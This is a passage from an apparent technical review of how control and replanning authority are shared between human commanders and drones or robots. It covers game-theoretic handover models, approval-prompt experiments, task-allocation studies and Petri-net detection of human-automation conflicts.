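Suppose the machine has control, and let Δ = *V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>H</sub>. This is the cost advantage of human control, or how much cheaper the rest of the mission would be with the human steering next. A machine that acts alone pays *a* for nothing, which leaves three sensible options. Subtracting *V*<sub>H</sub> from each gives these costs:

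- The machine keeps control: Δ
- The human overrides: (1 − *p*)Δ + *h*
- Both agree on a handover: *h* + *a*

Setting these equal in pairs gives three thresholds for Δ. Overriding is better than keeping control when Δ is above *h*/*p*. A handover is better than overriding when Δ is above *a*/(1 − *p*), and better than keeping control when Δ is above *h* + *a*.

In one example state of the drone, the cost of acting is 2 for the human and 3 for the machine. The table shows the cost of each option, again with *V*<sub>H</sub> subtracted.

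| Cost advantage Δ | Machine keeps control | Human overrides, *p* = 0.5 | Human overrides, *p* = 0.2 | Agreed handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 5 |

With *p* = 0.5, the machine should keep control when the cost advantage is below 4, the human should override between 4 and 6, and the two should agree on a handover above 6. With *p* = 0.2, overriding is never best, so the machine should keep control up to 5 and the two should agree on a handover above that.

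Overriding can be the best choice only if *p* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.4 here. When *p* is exactly 0.4, all three thresholds equal 5. Banik and Hovakimyan derive this critical value of *p* and suggest that designers use it to decide when to alert the operator or make intervening easier.

Control can pass from the human to the machine only through an agreed handover, which is worthwhile if machine control would be better than human control by more than *h* + *a* = 5. Small changes in conditions therefore don't make control switch back and forth.

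The theorem printed in both papers does not match these results for *p* = 0.2. It gives conditions for keeping control and for overriding, and prescribes a handover in all other cases. The layout makes it unclear whether the condition Δ ≤ *a*/(1 − *p*) belongs to keeping control or to overriding. If it belongs to keeping control, handovers start at Δ = 3.75. At Δ = 4, the team would then take a loss of 5 from a handover, compared with a loss of 4 from leaving the machine in control. This reading also fails for *p* = 0.5, where it prescribes an override at every value of Δ from 4 upwards and never a handover.

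If the condition applies to overriding, as the explanation in the quadrotor paper implies, handovers start at Δ = 10. At Δ = 7, the machine would keep control at a cost of 7, although a handover costs 5. The correct threshold is 5, according to the cost table.

The error arises because the proof in *Flip-Team* never compares keeping control with a handover. It only compares keeping control with overriding, and overriding with a handover. When *p* is below the critical value, the missing comparison is the only one that matters. A designer can avoid the error by calculating all three costs and picking the lowest.

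Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) remark in *Flip Co-op*, which presents an earlier version of the model, that doing nothing might be a "non-admissible" equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own action but both would do better by changing together. With *p* = 0.2 and Δ = 7, the cost rises from 7 to 7.6 if only the human acts and to 10 if only the machine acts, but falls to 5 if both act. A team with unreliable overrides therefore needs a good way for the two sides to agree.

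### The quadrotor simulation

In the quadrotor test, a simulated drone starts too high and has to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Two automatic controllers stand in for the human and the machine. The "human" corrects errors faster than the machine but at a higher cost. All costs grow with the square of the drone's deviation from the target state. The ratio of the human's takeover cost to the machine's is 0.3 to 0.2, so the critical value of *p* is 0.6. Banik and Hovakimyan set *p* to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 for the next thirteen and 0.4 for the last eight, to imitate changing attention.

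They ran 1,000 simulations from random starting points and compared four ways of assigning control.

| Method | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Human takes over when the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

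Flip-Team's cost is 6% lower than with the human always in control and 11% lower than with the machine always in control. The paper's conclusion contradicts these figures, giving reductions of 35% and 47%. The fixed limit did worse than never switching, so a simple rule for taking over can be worse than none. But Banik and Hovakimyan report only one value for the limit, and a different one might have done better.

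The paper also reports that the human keeps trying to override during the early steps, when *p* is 0.3, although its own critical value of 0.6 rules this out. The simulation may have applied the printed conditions literally, since the reading that starts handovers too early also prescribes overrides at low values of *p*. If so, the correct rule might lower the cost further.

In a second simulation in *Flip-Team*, a car keeps to its lane at 15 metres per second with *p* = 0.6. The worst-case cost is 18.65% lower than with the machine always in control, but only about 1.2% lower than with the human always in control. Most of the benefit in this case comes from giving control to the human, who is the better driver.

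### Other decision-process models

In Flip-Team, the two sides decide between themselves who is in control. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) gives that choice to a separate software manager, which learns by trial and error who should be in control. The manager steps in only when the team violates a constraint, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles, and it may reappoint the same driver if there is no better option. In simulated driving with a human and an automated driver, the team's performance reached up to about 187% of what the better driver achieved alone.

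This approach removes the need for requests, and the manager doesn't need information about either driver's goals. But the manager acts only after something has gone wrong. For the drones, the constraints would have to be strict enough to leave time to recover.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) addresses a different gap, the effect of a request on the human's later attention. Its model includes who has the initiative, how responsive the human is, and whether the mission is running normally or recovering from a problem. A machine using the model could ask for confirmation partly to keep a commander involved when their attention is drifting, or hold back a minor request so that the commander is free for a serious one. The paper covers one human and one machine and leaves its proofs and experiments to a longer version.

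### Known costs, shared goals and the meaning of *p*

Flip-Team requires numerical values for the risk of a clumsy handover, the effort of switching attention and the drone's tracking error, all on a single scale. A real team would struggle to supply these values, and the thresholds depend on them. If the human's takeover cost in the worked example were 4 instead of 2, the override threshold at *p* = 0.5 would rise from 4 to 8, and overriding would never be best.

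The override probability is harder still, because Banik and Hovakimyan describe it differently in two papers. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an override attempt succeeds, given interface delays and the system's design. In the quadrotor paper, it is the human's propensity to intervene, which depends on factors such as trust and workload. The two can differ greatly for the same person. For example, a bronze commander might attempt an override on only three occasions out of ten but succeed in nine out of ten attempts.

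The cost table is consistent with *p* only as the chance that an attempt succeeds, because the human incurs the full *h* on each attempt. If *p* were the chance that the human tries at all, the expected takeover cost would be *ph*, and overriding would beat keeping control whenever Δ exceeded *h*, whatever the value of *p*.

The quadrotor paper nevertheless proposes to estimate *p* by counting how often the human chooses to override when the machine has control and hasn't requested a handover. For the bronze commander, this gives 0.3, which is below the critical value of 0.4 in the worked example, so the model would never recommend an override. If *p* were instead set to the success rate of 0.9, the model would recommend an override once the cost advantage reached about 2.2. To use the model, a team would have to record failed and successful attempts separately.

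Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet calibrated *p* on real operators and leave experiments with people to future work. In the quadrotor simulation, they gave Flip-Team the exact values of *p* in advance.

Both Flip-Team and transfer-of-control strategies also assume that everyone wants the same outcome. A bronze commander who wants a closer look at a roof and a planning agent that needs the drone elsewhere would fill in the cost table differently. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that *p* falls below 1 because the human and the machine have different goals. They therefore sketch a version with *p* = 1 and separate costs for each side. This version requires a single function that changes by the same amount as either side's cost whenever that side changes its action. If one exists, the game is easier to solve, but the team still has to decide whose costs should count when the commander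 and the planning agent disagree.

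## Authority to change the plan

A bronze commander who wants a closer look at a roof can steer a drone there with the joystick or ask for a new plan that makes inspecting the roof the drone's next task. Steering affects one drone for as long as the commander holds the joystick. A new plan can affect more drones for longer, so authority over the controls does not automatically include authority over the plan.

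A plan coordinates several robots and people, so changing one robot's task can affect the others. If drone 1 stays at the roof, drone 2 may have to take over its next search area, and a rescue crew waiting for pictures of that area will get them later. The commander of drone 1 may have full authority to steer it without having the authority to reassign drone 2 or the crew.

A new plan also takes effect some time after the planning agent calculates it. Suppose the agent calculates a route from the drone's position at 10:00 and the silver commander approves it at 10:02. At 10 metres per second, the drone has flown 1.2 kilometres by then and used two more minutes of battery. The agent therefore has to check the route again before the drone follows it, and the approval should lapse if the route no longer works.

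Finally, a new plan can undo what another commander is doing. The second bronze commander may be manually controlling a drone to lower medical supplies when the new plan sends it elsewhere. A control guarantee, as defined earlier, stops another agent from taking a resource away, but it offers little protection if that agent can replace the plan and remove the task the commander needed the resource for.

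### Four powers over a revision

Replanning authority consists of four powers:

- Starting a revision: deciding that the team should reconsider the current plan.
- Proposing: putting forward a specific new plan.
- Approving: making the proposed plan the one the team follows.
- Rejecting: stopping the proposed plan from taking effect.

An agent can hold any of these powers without the others. A bronze commander who sees smoke near a route might be able to start a revision but not choose the new route. The same commander might be able to reject a plan that pulls their drone out of a delivery, although only the silver commander can approve a plan for the whole team. A commander who edits a proposal uses two powers, rejecting one plan and proposing another. The planning agent then has to check the edited version, since a small change to one drone's path may leave another without enough fuel.

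The table shows four common ways to divide the powers.

| Division | Who starts | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can reject | If the human does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Either | Planner | Human | Human | The old plan continues |
| Veto | Planner | Planner | Nobody needs to | Human, before a deadline | The new plan takes effect |
| Goals only | Human by changing the goals, planner otherwise | Planner | Planner | Human, only by changing the goals | The new plan takes effect |
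| Joint consent | Either | Either | Both | Either | No new plan takes effect |

The first two rows differ in what happens when the commander doesn't answer, although both can appear on the commander's screen as the same yes and no buttons. Suppose a proposed plan has a 90% chance of improving the mission by 10 units and a 10% chance of making it worse by 50. Adopting it without an answer gains 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 units on average, so a veto is better. If the possible harm is 100 units, adopting it loses 1 unit on average, so the team should require approval.

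This calculation assumes that the old plan still works. If a drone has just lost a motor, the team cannot keep following the old plan while it waits for an answer. It needs a third option, such as landing that drone and leaving the others on their routes.

Requiring more people to approve a plan makes it more likely that someone won't answer in time. If all three commanders in the larger drone team must approve a plan and each has an independent 90% chance of answering in time, all three answer in only 73% of cases. In the other 27%, the team loses the new plan, even if it is good. If the commanders had a veto instead, the plan could take effect in those cases without all three having looked at it.

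### A planner between one operator and many vehicles

A team can also divide replanning authority by the kind of change. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes a simulated military mission in which one operator supervises several uncrewed vehicles that search for, track and destroy targets. The operator decides which tasks belong in the plan, and the vehicles assign those tasks among themselves and plan their own routes.

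The vehicles divide tasks using an auction, the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each vehicle calculates how much a task would raise the score of its plan and bids that amount. If vehicle A's plan scores 40 points now and would score 52 with a new search task, A bids 12. If vehicle B would gain only 9 points, A gets the task. The vehicles exchange bids with their neighbours and repeat the process until no two claim the same task. Four vehicles can divide ten tasks in less than a second.

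The vehicles can swap tasks without the operator's approval, and the operator cannot assign a task to a particular vehicle. The vehicles schedule their own refuelling, but the operator must approve any weapon firing. If the radio link fails, the vehicles continue with the tasks the operator last approved.

The system performed up to 50% better when people guided the planner, but tasks that needed fast and precise calculation did not improve significantly. Guidance may have helped with searching because each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead to save computing time, so it could miss a promising area further away. The operator could see the whole map and create a search task in that area.

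This division suits vehicles that are interchangeable to the operator. But in the disaster team, each bronze commander watches one drone, so swapping two drones' tasks also swaps the commanders' work. A commander who has spent ten minutes studying one building would be looking at another. The planning agent could still adjust a path without asking, but it would need the silver commander's approval to swap tasks.

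### Triggers for replanning a route

The human or the planner also has to decide when to start revising the plan. *When does a human replan?* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2018) examines this decision for a robot crossing an area with obstacles and moving enemies. The user chooses how to balance speed, stealth and fuel savings. The planner suggests paths that strike different balances, and the user selects one. While the robot is moving, the planner can calculate a new path in under two seconds.

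Four triggers can interrupt the journey:

- Time: a fixed interval has passed.
- Change in intent: the current path no longer matches the mixture the user chose.
- Homotopy: the new path goes round the obstacles differently, so that nobody could bend one path into the other without crossing an obstacle.
- User: the user presses a button to pause the robot and replan.

With the first three triggers, the software starts the revision, proposes a new path and shows it alongside the old one, and the user chooses between them. The fourth trigger lets the user start a revision too.

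To detect a change in intent, the software first puts the costs of a path on a common scale. If *J<sub>i</sub>* is the path's cost for aim *i*, the scaled cost is

*o<sub>i</sub>* = (*J<sub>i</sub>* − min *J<sub>i</sub>*) / (max *J<sub>i</sub>* − min *J<sub>i</sub>*)

where the minimum and maximum come from the set of candidate paths. A cost of 0 is the best among the candidates and 1 is the worst. The user's preferences are weights *w<sub>i</sub>* that add up to 1. Because a high weight should go with a low cost, the software turns each weight round, using *h<sub>i</sub>* = 1.01 − *w<sub>i</sub>*. It then calculates the cosine similarity between the two lists of numbers:

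similarity = (*o* · *h*) / (|*o*| |*h*|)

The similarity is 1 when the costs are in exactly the proportions the preferences imply. The trigger fires if the similarity falls below its value for the original path.

In a simplified example with made-up costs, a drone has two aims. The commander gives speed a weight of 0.2 and avoiding smoke a weight of 0.8, so *h* = (0.81, 0.21).

| Situation | Time cost | Smoke cost | Similarity | Does the trigger fire? |
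|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.00 | No |
| Smoke drifts towards the route | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.89 | Yes |
| A tailwind makes the route faster | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | Yes |
| A headwind and more smoke double both costs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.00 | No |

The second row is the case the trigger is meant for. The third is a false alarm, since the route has become faster without getting smokier. In the fourth, the route is slower and smokier, but the trigger does not fire because cosine similarity depends only on the proportions between the costs, not their size. A designer could fix both errors by also comparing the current route's costs with the new route's, and prompting the commander only if switching would bring a worthwhile improvement.

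The time trigger offers some protection because it shows the commander a new route even if the other triggers have missed a problem. Shaikh and Goodrich also use it to limit interruptions. After a change-in-intent or homotopy trigger, the next one must wait for a time trigger. With a one-minute interval, a drone flying at 10 metres per second could cover almost 600 metres before the software reported a second serious change, so an urgent danger would need an exception to the limit.

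Shaikh and Goodrich tried the triggers in simulations and planned a user study to learn which ones people find helpful. Their paper explains how to generate the prompts but not how many a person can handle.

### How often to ask for approval

Each prompt to consider a proposed plan takes the operator's attention away from the mission. In a 15-minute session, an operator prompted every 30 seconds has 30 proposals to consider, while one prompted every 120 seconds has only seven. If comparing two plans takes 15 seconds, the first operator spends half the session comparing plans and the second about 12%.

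Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested prompts at intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds on the same kind of simulated mission. At each prompt, a lit button and a sound signaled that the planner had found a better schedule. The operator could accept it, reject it or try to modify it, and could also start a revision at any other time. More frequent prompts raised operators' workload and lowered system performance.

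Some operators generally replanned when the software prompted them, while others ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative. The second group had a higher workload and achieved less with the vehicles. However, Cummings and colleagues did not assign people to these groups, so skill or attitude may explain part of the difference. People with video game experience cooperated more with the planner, for example, and those with negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft tended to perform worse.

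One remedy is to let operators set the interval themselves. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, added a dial that ranged from 1 to 360 seconds and an option to turn the prompts off. The 29 operators, aged 18 to 31, had all used the simulation before. Each completed three 15-minute missions, one each with the dial starting at 30, 45 and 120 seconds, in varying order.

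Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, and the starting value affected where they left it. The average interval over a mission was 65 seconds when the dial started at 30, 70 seconds when it started at 45, and 102 seconds when it started at 120. Clare and colleagues call this a framing effect, but much of it may be inertia. Of the 29 operators, 12 never touched the dial when it started at 30 seconds, and 13 never touched it when it started at 45.

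The starting value also affected performance. Operators found the fewest targets, and tracked them for the least time, when the dial started at 30 seconds. They destroyed more hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds than at any other starting value. The area they searched did not differ significantly between starting values.

It is not clear how the starting value had these effects. On average, operators looked at new plans about equally often whatever the starting value, and the average interval they chose did not correlate with any measure of performance. The burst of prompts at the start of a mission may have done lasting damage before operators had time to adjust the dial, but Clare and colleagues did not test this explanation.

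Workload, measured by the share of time operators were busy and by their own ratings, no longer differed between the starting values. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators regulate their workload. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from comparing two experiments, because the second had no group with fixed intervals. The dial did not improve performance overall.

The best interval also depends on the mission's goal. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, an earlier account of the work with the dial, Maere and Clare (2010) report that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. A disaster team faces a similar choice between reacting quickly to each new sighting and letting drones finish the searches they have begun. No interval from these experiments, including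 45 seconds, would transfer directly to such a team.

### Who should assign the work

In many human-robot teams, a planner tells people as well as robots what to do. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, studied this in a mock factory. Each participant assembled a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant, who was played by an experimenter. The people could fetch and build part kits, while the robot could only fetch them.

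The experiment compared three ways of assigning tasks when the team had to reschedule its work: the participant assigned all the tasks, the participant chose their own and the robot assigned the rest, or the robot assigned them all. The robot always decided the order of the tasks, so the experiment tested only the effect of who assigned them.

Participants preferred to leave the whole allocation to the robot, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to prefer sharing it. Giving participants more authority made the team work together less smoothly (*p* < 0.02) and made them less willing to work with the robot again (*p* < 0.001). The robot was also better than people at doing part or all of the allocation. Participants who assigned tasks themselves tended to take on a disproportionate share of the work.

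In a second experiment, a person with the same limited abilities replaced the robot as co-leader. Participants valued the human co-leader more than the robot, but authority over the allocation raised their opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the person.

The task suited the software because finding the best schedule under strict time limits is a hard calculation, and the software had the necessary data about the kits and the workers. A silver commander, however, may know something that isn't in the planner's data, such as that a crew is exhausted or that a road on the map has collapsed.

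Giving orders by algorithm worked less well in disaster-response trials. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings describe trials in which a scheduling agent replaced the human team leader and gave team members some control over their actions. Members' individual choices could add up to poor decisions for the team. The agent did not understand the constraints people were under, and often could not predict the consequences of their choices or warn them. Putting a human mediator between the agent and the team worked best, and also did better than a team of people without software.

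Rejecting an assignment is riskier when each person sees only their own part of the plan. If a job needs two people and one turns it down because another job is closer, the second person may be unable to start. A mediator who sees the whole plan can ask for the reason and pass it to the software as a constraint, or persuade the person to go. This fits the earlier pilot studies, in which responders accepted a computed plan more readily once silver commanders had analysed and modified it.

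But a mediator can become a bottleneck. Ramchurn and colleagues imagine a swarm of drones that needs to split up for more detailed work. The drones could propose the new plan to the tactical commander and wait, or call on available operators directly when there is no time to consult the commander. The second option is quicker, but it lets the software change people's assignments without involving the one person who knows how they fit together.

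### Supervisor or collaborator

In joint consent, neither side can impose a plan on the other. *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016) compared joint consent with ordinary supervision in a treasure hunt. A robot searched an arena that the human could not see, and it did not have enough energy to visit every room. The team had to decide which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether the robot's pictures showed treasure.

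In supervisor mode, the person made all three decisions and the robot obeyed. In collaborator mode, the person and the robot's software each prepared a travel plan. The software then compared its own information with what the person had told it and chose a type of dialogue. If the person and the software disagreed, one tried to persuade the other. If only one had the information, the other asked for it, and if neither had it, they looked for an answer together. The robot moved only after they agreed.

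Sixty people, nearly all undergraduates, each played in both modes, with half starting in each. Twenty-seven used real robots and 33 used simulated ones. The table gives the main results. *F* compares the difference between the modes with the variation within them, and values above about 6.9 were significant at the 1% level.

| Measure | Collaborator mode compared with supervisor mode | *F* |
|---|---|---|
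| Time spent deciding | Longer | 55.3 |
| Time spent carrying out the plan | Shorter | 24.3 |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.3 |
| Game score | Higher | 15.0 |
| Trust in the robot | Higher | 52.5 |
| Ease of collaboration | Higher | 18.5 |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 21.4 |
| Effort of communicating | No significant difference | 0.7 |
| Mental demand | No significant difference | 0.2 |

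Participants also overwhelmingly preferred the collaborating robot for both simple and complex tasks. The *F* values indicate that the significant differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences were. Azhar and Sklar also misread a normality test, taking low *p*-values as evidence that their data were normally distributed when they are evidence against it. The *F* values are high enough that this error probably doesn't change the main results.

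A more serious problem is that the two modes also differed in how much planning help people received. In supervisor mode, people planned the route by looking at a map, without distance estimates or other help. In collaborator mode, they could compare their own plan with the software's. The shorter routes may have come from the route planner, the discussion, or both. An experiment could separate these effects by giving supervisors the same computed plan and letting them ignore it.

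Joint consent can also cause a deadlock. The rules of the dialogue guarantee that the discussion ends, but it can end without agreement. The drone then needs a fallback that requires nobody's consent, as it does when a control request goes unanswered, because otherwise anyone who can reject a plan can ground the drone.

### Performance, workload and acceptance

The experiments do not support a general rule that people should have more or less authority over plans. Gombolay and colleagues found that human choices made the allocation worse, while Cummings and colleagues found that human guidance made the search better. These results are compatible because people had different powers and information in the two studies. The factory software could calculate a good allocation from the information it already had, but the search vehicles needed someone to suggest places beyond their planning horizon.

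People therefore seem to contribute more by supplying goals and missing facts than by redoing calculations. For example, a silver commander who knows that a bridge has collapsed should tell the planning agent instead of moving each affected drone by hand. The agent can then account for the collapse in later plans too.

The number of decisions also helps reconcile the workload results. Azhar and Sklar's participants agreed on a travel plan once per game, and reported no more mental demand than when they gave orders. Operators of several vehicles had to judge a new schedule as often as every 30 seconds while identifying targets and answering messages. Approving a plan before take-off may add little to a commander's workload, but approving every adjustment during the flight can take up much of the time they need for the mission.

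Acceptance depends partly on whether the person and the planner have the same priorities. The planner frustrated about 35% of participants in the experiment with fixed prompting intervals. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, quotes one who complained that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do". When priorities differ, being able to reject a proposal is of limited use, because the next one will also follow the planner's priorities.

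Clare therefore let operators change the planner's objective. An experiment with 30 people compared a fixed objective with two adjustable versions: in one, operators chose a single quantity to optimise, and in the other, they could choose any combination of equally weighted quantities. Performance and workload did not differ significantly between the fixed and adjustable objectives overall. Operators rated their own performance and confidence highest when they could combine several quantities.

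Choosing a single quantity for the planner to optimize improved results on individual goals, such as finding new targets, but led to some violations of the rules of engagement, including destroying a target without permission. Authority to set goals can do more damage than authority over one proposal, because a poorly chosen goal affects every later plan. Important limits should remain in force whichever goal the commander selects.

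A high acceptance rate isn't always good for the mission. Clare (2013) found in *Modeling real-time human-automation collaborative scheduling of unmanned vehicles* that people who often played video games were more likely to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed to trust it less achieved 10% better system performance than gamers primed to trust it more. In the earlier experiment, however, gamers had benefited from cooperating with the planner. Operators need to use the planner's suggestions but also notice the bad ones, so the number of proposals they approve is a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

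The participants' preferences also come from short sessions in which nobody's job was at stake. Gombolay and colleagues raise the possibility that workers who lose control over their tasks will feel devalued, and that productivity will eventually suffer. Sessions with Lego kits this short cannot show whether this happens over several months. Willingness to let a robot assign tasks also does not mean that people would accept one that disobeys them.

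These experiments predate planners built on language models. With such a planner, a commander might explain a priority in ordinary words instead of choosing from a list of quantities, which could reduce the frustration that Clare describes. Comparing two plans for several drones would still take attention, so frequent prompts would probably remain a problem. A fluent explanation might also make people more likely to approve a bad plan. The older results are better evidence about the limits of human attention than about how well people and a language-model planner would agree on priorities.

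For the disaster team, the evidence favours letting the planning agent propose complete allocations and adjust paths within a task the silver commander has already approved. The silver commander would have to approve any change that moves work between people. Bronze commanders would report facts the planner lacks, and could reject a revision that interrupted a delivery under way. This arrangement is an inference from experiments with different teams and tasks, so the commanders would need to try it in exercises before relying on it.

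## Conflicts of authority and how they are detected

An authority conflict occurs when two agents act or decide incompatibly about the same resource and the difference matters to the mission. For example, a bronze commander might steer a drone towards a roof while the drone's software keeps turning it back to its planned route. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *What the heck is it doing?*, describe such a clash as two actions that tend to take the system to different states. They count it as a conflict only if it affects something important, such as safety or mission success. Two commanders who want headings one degree apart are not in conflict if both headings give the same pictures.

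Agents can also disagree without being in conflict. If the commander thinks the planned route is poor but lets the drone follow it, only one agent's decision takes effect. But if the commander promises a rescue crew pictures of the roof while the planning agent schedules the drone for another street, their decisions conflict even before anyone touches the joystick.

Both agents expect a planned handover, so it isn't a conflict. Mercier and colleagues contrast planned changes of authority with unexpected ones, such as an operator taking over after noticing a fault. After an unexpected change, one agent may continue with a plan that no longer applies. The same can happen after a planned handover if one side misses it.

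### Logical, physical and knowledge conflicts

Pizziol and colleagues distinguish three classes of conflict, which need different remedies. Their examples involve two agents flying the same aircraft.

| Class | What clashes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | The agents' goals contradict each other. | At 4,000 feet, one agent wants to climb to 6,000 and the other wants to descend to 2,000. | Find a trade-off between the goals. |
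| Physical | The goals are independent but need the same limited resource. | One agent wants to climb and the other to turn, but the engines lack the thrust for both. | Share the resource. |
| Knowledge | The goals agree but the agents' information differs. | Both want to reach 5,000 feet, but one thinks the aircraft is at 6,000 and the other thinks it is at 4,000. | Compare and correct the information. |

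In the first and third examples, one agent pushes the aircraft up and the other pushes it down. Software that only compares control inputs would detect both conflicts but could not determine which remedy to use. The wrong remedy can be dangerous. For example, if a commander steers a drone off its route to avoid a power line that is missing from the map, a heading halfway between the commander's and the original one might hit the line.

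### Finding a conflict with a Petri net

Knowledge conflicts are often automation surprises, in which a machine does something its operator did not expect. Pizziol and colleagues look for these conflicts using Petri nets, the diagrams that Mercier and colleagues used for authority relations. A Petri net has places, which represent conditions, and transitions, which represent changes. A token in a place means that the condition holds. A transition can fire when all its input places contain tokens and its event occurs. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the transition's output places. The marking is the arrangement of tokens at a given moment.

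One case occurred by chance in July 2011, during a test of Ressac, an uncrewed helicopter at the French aerospace laboratory Onera. The flight plan had three phases, which took the helicopter to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma in turn. A safety pilot could take manual control at any time with a switch that cut off the automation, but the software could not detect the switch's position.

The net has one set of places for the software and another for the human side, meaning the ground station's display and the crew's procedure. When the helicopter reaches alpha, the software's token moves from phase 1 to phase 2 and the software sends a message to the ground station. The human side's token moves to phase 2 only if this message arrives while the autopilot is engaged. The table shows what happened.

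| Event | Software | Human side |
|---|---|---|
| The flight begins. | Phase 1 | Phase 1 |
| Rain starts and the safety pilot takes over. | Phase 1 | Phase 1 |
| While trying to land, the pilot happens to fly over alpha. | Phase 2 | Phase 1 |
| The rain stops and the pilot re-engages the autopilot. | Phase 2 | Phase 1 |

The helicopter then headed for beta, although the crew had expected it to resume its flight to alpha. They thought it had malfunctioned and began to panic. About a dozen other team members were present, but nobody interpreted the helicopter's behaviour correctly.

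A reader can see the mismatch in the last row, but a program would need a list of every combination of places that counts as one. Pizziol and colleagues consider such a list hardly possible to write, so they look for a blockage instead. The human side's token is stuck in phase 1 because the transition to phase 2 needs a message that the software has already sent and will not repeat. This transition is called dead because it can never fire again.

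In a second case, the blockage was in the autopilot. The pilot of an MD-88 airliner set a target altitude, and the autopilot began to level off as the aircraft approached it. The pilot then selected a different climb mode, which cancelled the levelling-off. When the aircraft reached the target altitude, the autopilot had no transition left that could hold it there, so the aircraft kept climbing, and the pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

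The general pattern involves what Pizziol and colleagues call a hidden transition. Suppose the drone's software and the commander each have a token in "searching", and a joint decision to return to base would move both tokens to "returning". If a low battery moves only the software's token, the joint transition is dead because one of its input places is empty.

A designer can prevent a conflict of authority by requiring the two sides to decide together or by having the software inform the commander. Informing the commander is less certain to work when the commander is human, because a person can miss or misread a message. Deciding together may be too slow if the robot's battery is nearly empty.

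### Testing the predictions on pilots

In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tested whether the conflicts they found in a Petri net would trouble pilots. They designed an autopilot, identified three hidden transitions that left another transition dead, and recreated all three in a flight simulator with ten general aviation pilots.

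| Situation | What the autopilot did | Pilots who faced it | Noticed it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control orders the pilot to level off near maximum speed. | Climbed, to avoid going too fast | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| A jet stream briefly pushes the aircraft past maximum speed. | Disconnected, while the overspeed alarm suppressed the disconnection alarm | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Air traffic control orders the pilot to speed up during a descent. | Levelled off | 9 | 8 | 1 |

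The first situation was the most dangerous, because the pilots were levelling off to avoid another aircraft 600 feet above them. Those who missed the change said they had been busy programming the autopilot. In the third situation, most pilots noticed that something was wrong but thought the autopilot had failed.

These pilots had completed a tutorial on the autopilot and an hour of training that included all three situations, and they knew the purpose of the experiment. Pizziol and colleagues propose recurrent training, redesigning the transitions, and displaying an explanation of what the autopilot is doing as remedies, but the results suggest that training alone would not be enough.

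The net classed the three conflicts alike, although seven of ten pilots resolved the second and only one of nine resolved each of the others. Designers can therefore use it to locate possible conflicts, but not to judge how serious they are. Pizziol and colleagues also cannot guarantee that the method finds every conflict. Their experiment did not include mode changes that the net had classed as harmless, so it does not show whether those would have caused less trouble.

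### Operators who missed a robot's change of plan

In an experiment at ISAE, the French aeronautical and space institute, Mercier and colleagues created a conflict between a ground robot and its remote operator. The robot searched for targets, and the operator drove it manually to identify each one. While the operator was concentrating on a target, the experimenters simulated a battery fault, and the robot started returning to base.

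The screen showed this in three ways: the battery icon turned from green to orange, the driving mode changed from "manual" to "supervised" after blinking twice, and the words "return to base" appeared. Even so, 10 of the 14 operators kept trying to identify the target and did not understand why the robot was resisting. In nine of these cases, the conflict lasted 50 seconds. The other four operators understood after 6 to 35 seconds.

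An eye tracker recorded where the operators looked. Seven of the ten who failed had looked at one or two of the signs, so seeing a sign was not enough. All four who succeeded had looked at the battery icon and at least one of the other signs, and so had seen both the cause of the robot's behaviour and its effect.

Tessier and Dehais call this narrow focus attentional tunnelling. They describe a vicious circle in which an unexpected change of plan causes a conflict, the operator concentrates on resolving it and misses the alarms, and the operator's understanding of the situation gets worse. They give slightly different counts (9 of 13 operators) for what appears to be the same experiment.

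Tessier and Dehais also tried to detect tunnelling automatically by measuring how long the operator looked at the video, how many other parts of the screen they checked, and their heart rate and its variability. In the two examples they present, the warning level matched what observers had seen. It stayed high for an operator who never understood the conflict and fell within about 10 seconds for one who did. But in both cases it had already risen during manual driving, before the conflict began. A high level may therefore only mean that the operator is concentrating, so the software would need separate evidence of a conflict.

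### Changing the plan, the authority or the operator's attention

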